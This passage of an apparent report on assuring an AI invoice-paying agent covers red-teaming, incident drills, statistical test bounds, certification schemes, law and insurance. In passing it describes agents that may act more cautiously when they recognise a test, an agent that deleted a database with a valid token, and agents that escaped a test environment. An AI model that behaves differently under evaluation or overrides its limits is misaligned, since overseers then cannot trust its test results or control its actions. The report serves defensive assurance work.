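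The company should run each scenario many times, because the model may take different steps each time. If a problem occurs in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance that 20 runs will miss it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also suggest chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system. For example, slowing down the payment system's replies would show whether the harness pays twice.

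Red-teamers then attack the whole system, and they need to be free to adapt their attacks. If they send the same 200 hostile invoices every quarter, developers can tune a filter to those 200, and the score will improve whether or not the agent is safer. A good red team learns what the defences are, works out why an attempt failed and changes the next one. Its report should state how long the team had, how many attempts it made, what it knew and what counted as success, because one afternoon without a successful attack is little evidence that the system is safe.

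Human testers are expensive. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab and co-founded the AI-security company Virtue AI, told Help Net Security that companies with few resources should automate routine test attacks and save people for high-stakes agents. In his lab's research, selecting attacks automatically cut computing costs by 42% to 58% compared with simpler methods.

An incident drill tests how people respond when an agent has to be stopped. For example, a tester might change a tool's description on a test copy of the system at six on a Friday evening. The company then records when the alert reached someone, when that person stopped the agent, when its old token stopped working and when staff could list the payments that had gone out. At least some drills should be unannounced, because staff can prepare for the ones they know about. A drill can show, before a real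 incident does, that nobody else knows how to pause the agent when the only analyst is on holiday.

### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose the company picks 300 of last year's invoices at random, and the agent handles every one correctly. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 correct results is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher failure rate, the chance is lower. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. At 10,000 invoices a month, a 1% failure rate would still mean about 100 errors a month.

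For n clean tests, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n:

| Tests | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Wrong invoices a month, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |

The actual failure rate may be far lower than this limit. The limit holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. If a tester makes 300 invoices by changing the date and amount on 30 originals, the company may learn little more than it would from 30 tests, for which the limit is 9.5%. The limit also doesn't apply if the agent fails three tests and developers adjust its instructions until all 300 pass. The instructions have then been tuned to those invoices, so the company needs to test the agent on a fresh sample.

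The calculation is useless against an attacker, however large the sample. Suppose the agent fails on one in 100,000 possible invoice wordings. A random sample of 300 would show no failures 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who has found one of the bad wordings by testing a similar agent can put it on every invoice, and the failure rate on those invoices could be close to 100%.

The company should therefore use the bound for accidental errors, such as misreading an amount. For deliberate fraud, it needs evidence from barriers that hold when the model fails, and from red teams at least as skilled and persistent as the attackers it expects.

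### Tests that an agent may recognise

Results can also mislead if the agent behaves differently in a test. The six agencies warn that agents may alter their behaviour during evaluation, because designers optimise them to do well on important tests. An agent could do this without intending to deceive. In a typical test, the suppliers have names like "Test Ltd", the mailbox holds ten messages instead of 40,000, and no other agents are running. If the agent is more careful in those conditions, the measured failure rate will be too low.

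The company can make the test harder for the agent to recognise by using copies of real invoices, a full mailbox and a payment system that accepts requests without sending money. The agencies recommend varying when evaluations run and whether other agents are present. The company can then compare the test results with its monitoring records. If the agent passed 6% of invoices to staff in the test but passes only 2% of similar invoices in live use, it may be less cautious when the payments are real.

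The agencies also say that evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That warning is fair for the model's behaviour but too strong for the controls around it, because the payment system refuses an unknown account whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

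### Which changes void old results

A test result applies to the system the company tested. Several ordinary changes can make it out of date:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every test in which the model took part, including the red-teaming |
| New standing instructions or harness | The same, plus tests of any control inside the harness |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | Combinations that include the tool, and attacks through its output |
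| Wider access or a higher payment limit | Tests of the new limit, and the estimate of the worst loss |
| New gateway policy or payment software | The tests that used a script in place of the model |
| A second agent that shares data or hands over work | Combinations across both agents |

Tests that used a script instead of the model remain valid when the model changes. This is a good practical reason to base the most important claims on controls outside the model. Otherwise the company would have to rebuild its whole case each time the provider released an update.

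Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, told Help Net Security that model updates, prompt changes and reconfigurations should automatically trigger a set of test attacks. People would then investigate only meaningful differences from the previous results. This works when a company using the model knows about the change, but a provider may update a model without changing its name. The company should therefore ask for a fixed version, and run a small set of tests every night in case it doesn't get one.

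Evidence can also go out of date without any update, because the agent's memory grows and the invoices change. Mirto and colleagues argue that validation has to continue after deployment, with fresh evidence. They cite US guidance that lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device plan certain changes in advance, along with how it will check them. Other companies could do the same. For example, the invoice company could agree with its board that a new model version may go live after it passes a named set of tests, but that a higher payment limit always needs a new decision.

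### What certificates cover and who pays the auditor

A company that buys an agent is more likely to get a certificate or an audit report from the seller than a full safety case, which sellers rarely provide. Certificates and audit reports cover quite different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. An organisation earns the certificate by showing an accredited certifier that it has suitable policies, responsibilities and processes. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the certifiers. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for managing AI, but a company could hold it even if nobody had ever tested whether its agent could be fooled. Help Net Security points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't address technical controls such as checking the details of a tool request or testing the containment of several agents. The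 point is sound, but the article covers a briefing by a group that promotes AIUC-1, a rival kind of standard.

The usual security audit of a software supplier is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines general controls such as logins, backups and change management. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, sets the rules. It has proposed new criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and KPMG expects them to cover emerging technologies such as AI. For now, a clean SOC 2 report may contain nothing about prompt injection. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* also reports warnings that the push for quick, high-volume reports may reduce their quality and objectivity.

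AIUC-1 is the closest of these to a test of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against it, describes a process of four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC assesses the customer's gaps.
2. AIUC works with the customer to fix them.
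3. AIUC attacks the agent with tests for risks such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

AIUC then issues the certificate and retests the agent every quarter. It also sells insurance for certified agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Schellman says it is only an independent assessor and has no conflicts of interest. That may be true of its own work, but the customer still chooses the auditor, and AIUC tests an agent after helping to repair it. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears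 itself.

The scheme is gaining support anyway. BSI, the British standards body, now conducts audits for AIUC certification, and KPMG lists itself, Cursor and Lovable among the holders. In October, the AICPA partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The partnership gives AIUC the backing from an established body that it had lacked, but doesn't show that certified agents cause fewer incidents. Koyejo acknowledges that nobody has yet done a large, long-term comparison.

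NIST plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* includes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. Both are still proposals, so a supplier can't yet comply with them. The most recent document, from January 2026, is an outline for predictive AI.

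| Scheme | What it examines | What it may leave out | State in December 2026 | Who pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Whether a particular agent resists attack | In use, with accredited certifiers | The organisation |
| SOC 2 | General controls over a service | Risks specific to agents | In use, with new criteria under consultation | The supplier |
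| AIUC-1 | One agent's controls and its response to attacks | Other agents, tools and versions | In use since 2025 | The agent's supplier |
| NIST's agent overlays | Security controls for agents | Any certificate | Proposed | Nobody, since there is no audit |

Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make a certificate worthless. The certificate's scope is usually a more pressing problem. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the seller decides which agent to certify and with which tools. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. If the invoice company connects a certified agent to its own payment system, no auditor has tested that combination.

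### Legal duties of companies that use agents

Much of the law that applies to the invoice agent never mentions AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The document-signing renewal could therefore bind the company.

Blaming the software probably won't help either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling concerned a small claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning would fit an agent that promises a supplier early payment.

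Data-protection law also applies already. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The rule is the same whether a thief or an agent caused the breach. If the invoice company can't tell from its records whose details its agent sent out, it will struggle to meet that deadline.

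The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classifies as high-risk, which include screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk. A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A company that builds an agent for a high-risk use of its own can also be subject to the heavier duties of a provider, which include risk management and technical documentation.

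These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The delay gives companies time to collect evidence, but a company that buys a hiring agent on a three-year contract today will still be using it when the duties begin.

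Some sectors already have stricter rules. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to test their systems, report major incidents and manage the risks from technology suppliers. Mirto and colleagues describe binding EU rules that require medical device makers to keep monitoring their products after sale. A bank or device maker may therefore need a safety case for an agent years before the AI Act requires anything similar.

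### Legal duties of model developers

Other new laws apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The invoice company won't need such an audit because it rents its model. It may benefit from its provider's audits, but they won't test the invoice company's payment limits.

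California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI developed the models and ran the agents, but the case could also matter to companies that only run them. If the court accepts the state's argument, people harmed by another company's agent may make a similar one. Well-publicised incidents also make it harder for any company to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to leave its test environment. But the court hasn't decided the case, and a developer that switches off safeguards to test hacking is in a very different position from a company that uses an agent to pay invoices.

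### Dividing responsibility with suppliers

The six agencies say developers should train and test agents against abuse, while vendors and operators should share the work of deploying agents safely and monitoring them in use. The agencies also want each organisation's policies to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

The invoice agent's model provider can test how well the model resists hostile text, and the harness vendor can keep credentials out of the text the model reads. But only the company using the agent knows its business well enough to decide which suppliers are approved, how much the agent may pay and who answers an alert on a Saturday.

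The contract should give the company notice before the model or tools change, permission to test its own copy of the agent by attacking it, access to logs and a deadline for the supplier to report incidents. The company also needs to know the limit on the supplier's liability. If the supplier charges $60,000 a year and limits its liability to a year's fees, the company would bear nearly all of a $2.3 million loss, even if the supplier was entirely at fault.

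### What insurers will cover

Insurance may pay part of that loss, depending on which policy applies. General liability insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January, the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market released CG 40 47, an exclusion for injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI (Salangsang, 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). Some large insurers have also sought approval to exclude AI from policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

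Cyber insurers have mostly gone the other way. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, with exclusions under discussion only in some parts of the industry. Salangsang, who co-founded a company called Truscott, says that leading insurers now add wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI. Even so, most cyber policies assume that somebody broke in:

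| Loss | Likely treatment under a cyber policy |
|---|---|
| An attacker uses a hostile invoice to steal suppliers' data | Probably covered, as a conventional breach that involved AI |
| A fake video of the finance director persuades a clerk to send money | Covered by some policies' newer wording |
| The agent deletes records with its own valid credentials | Uncertain, because there was no intruder |
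| The agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision | Uncertain, because some insurers may treat it as a business loss |
| One provider's model fails and harms thousands of customers at once | Excluded by some insurers |

The uncertain rows include the failures most distinctive of agents. PocketOS lost its database to an agent with a valid token, and Salangsang uses that case to argue that coverage may become less likely as a company gives its agents more autonomy. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on.

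A policy that covers AI may still pay much less than the company expects. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. If the invoice agent made $2.3 million in wrong payments and the company recovered none of the money, it would still lose $1.8 million under that policy. The $100,000 daily limit would cost far less than extra insurance, and it would work even if the insurer disputed the claim.

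Insurers increasingly ask about AI at renewal, so the company can offer them its safety case and drill results. It should also describe the PocketOS deletion to its insurer and ask whether the policy would pay if the company's own server agent did the same. If the insurer says yes, the company should get that written into the policy.
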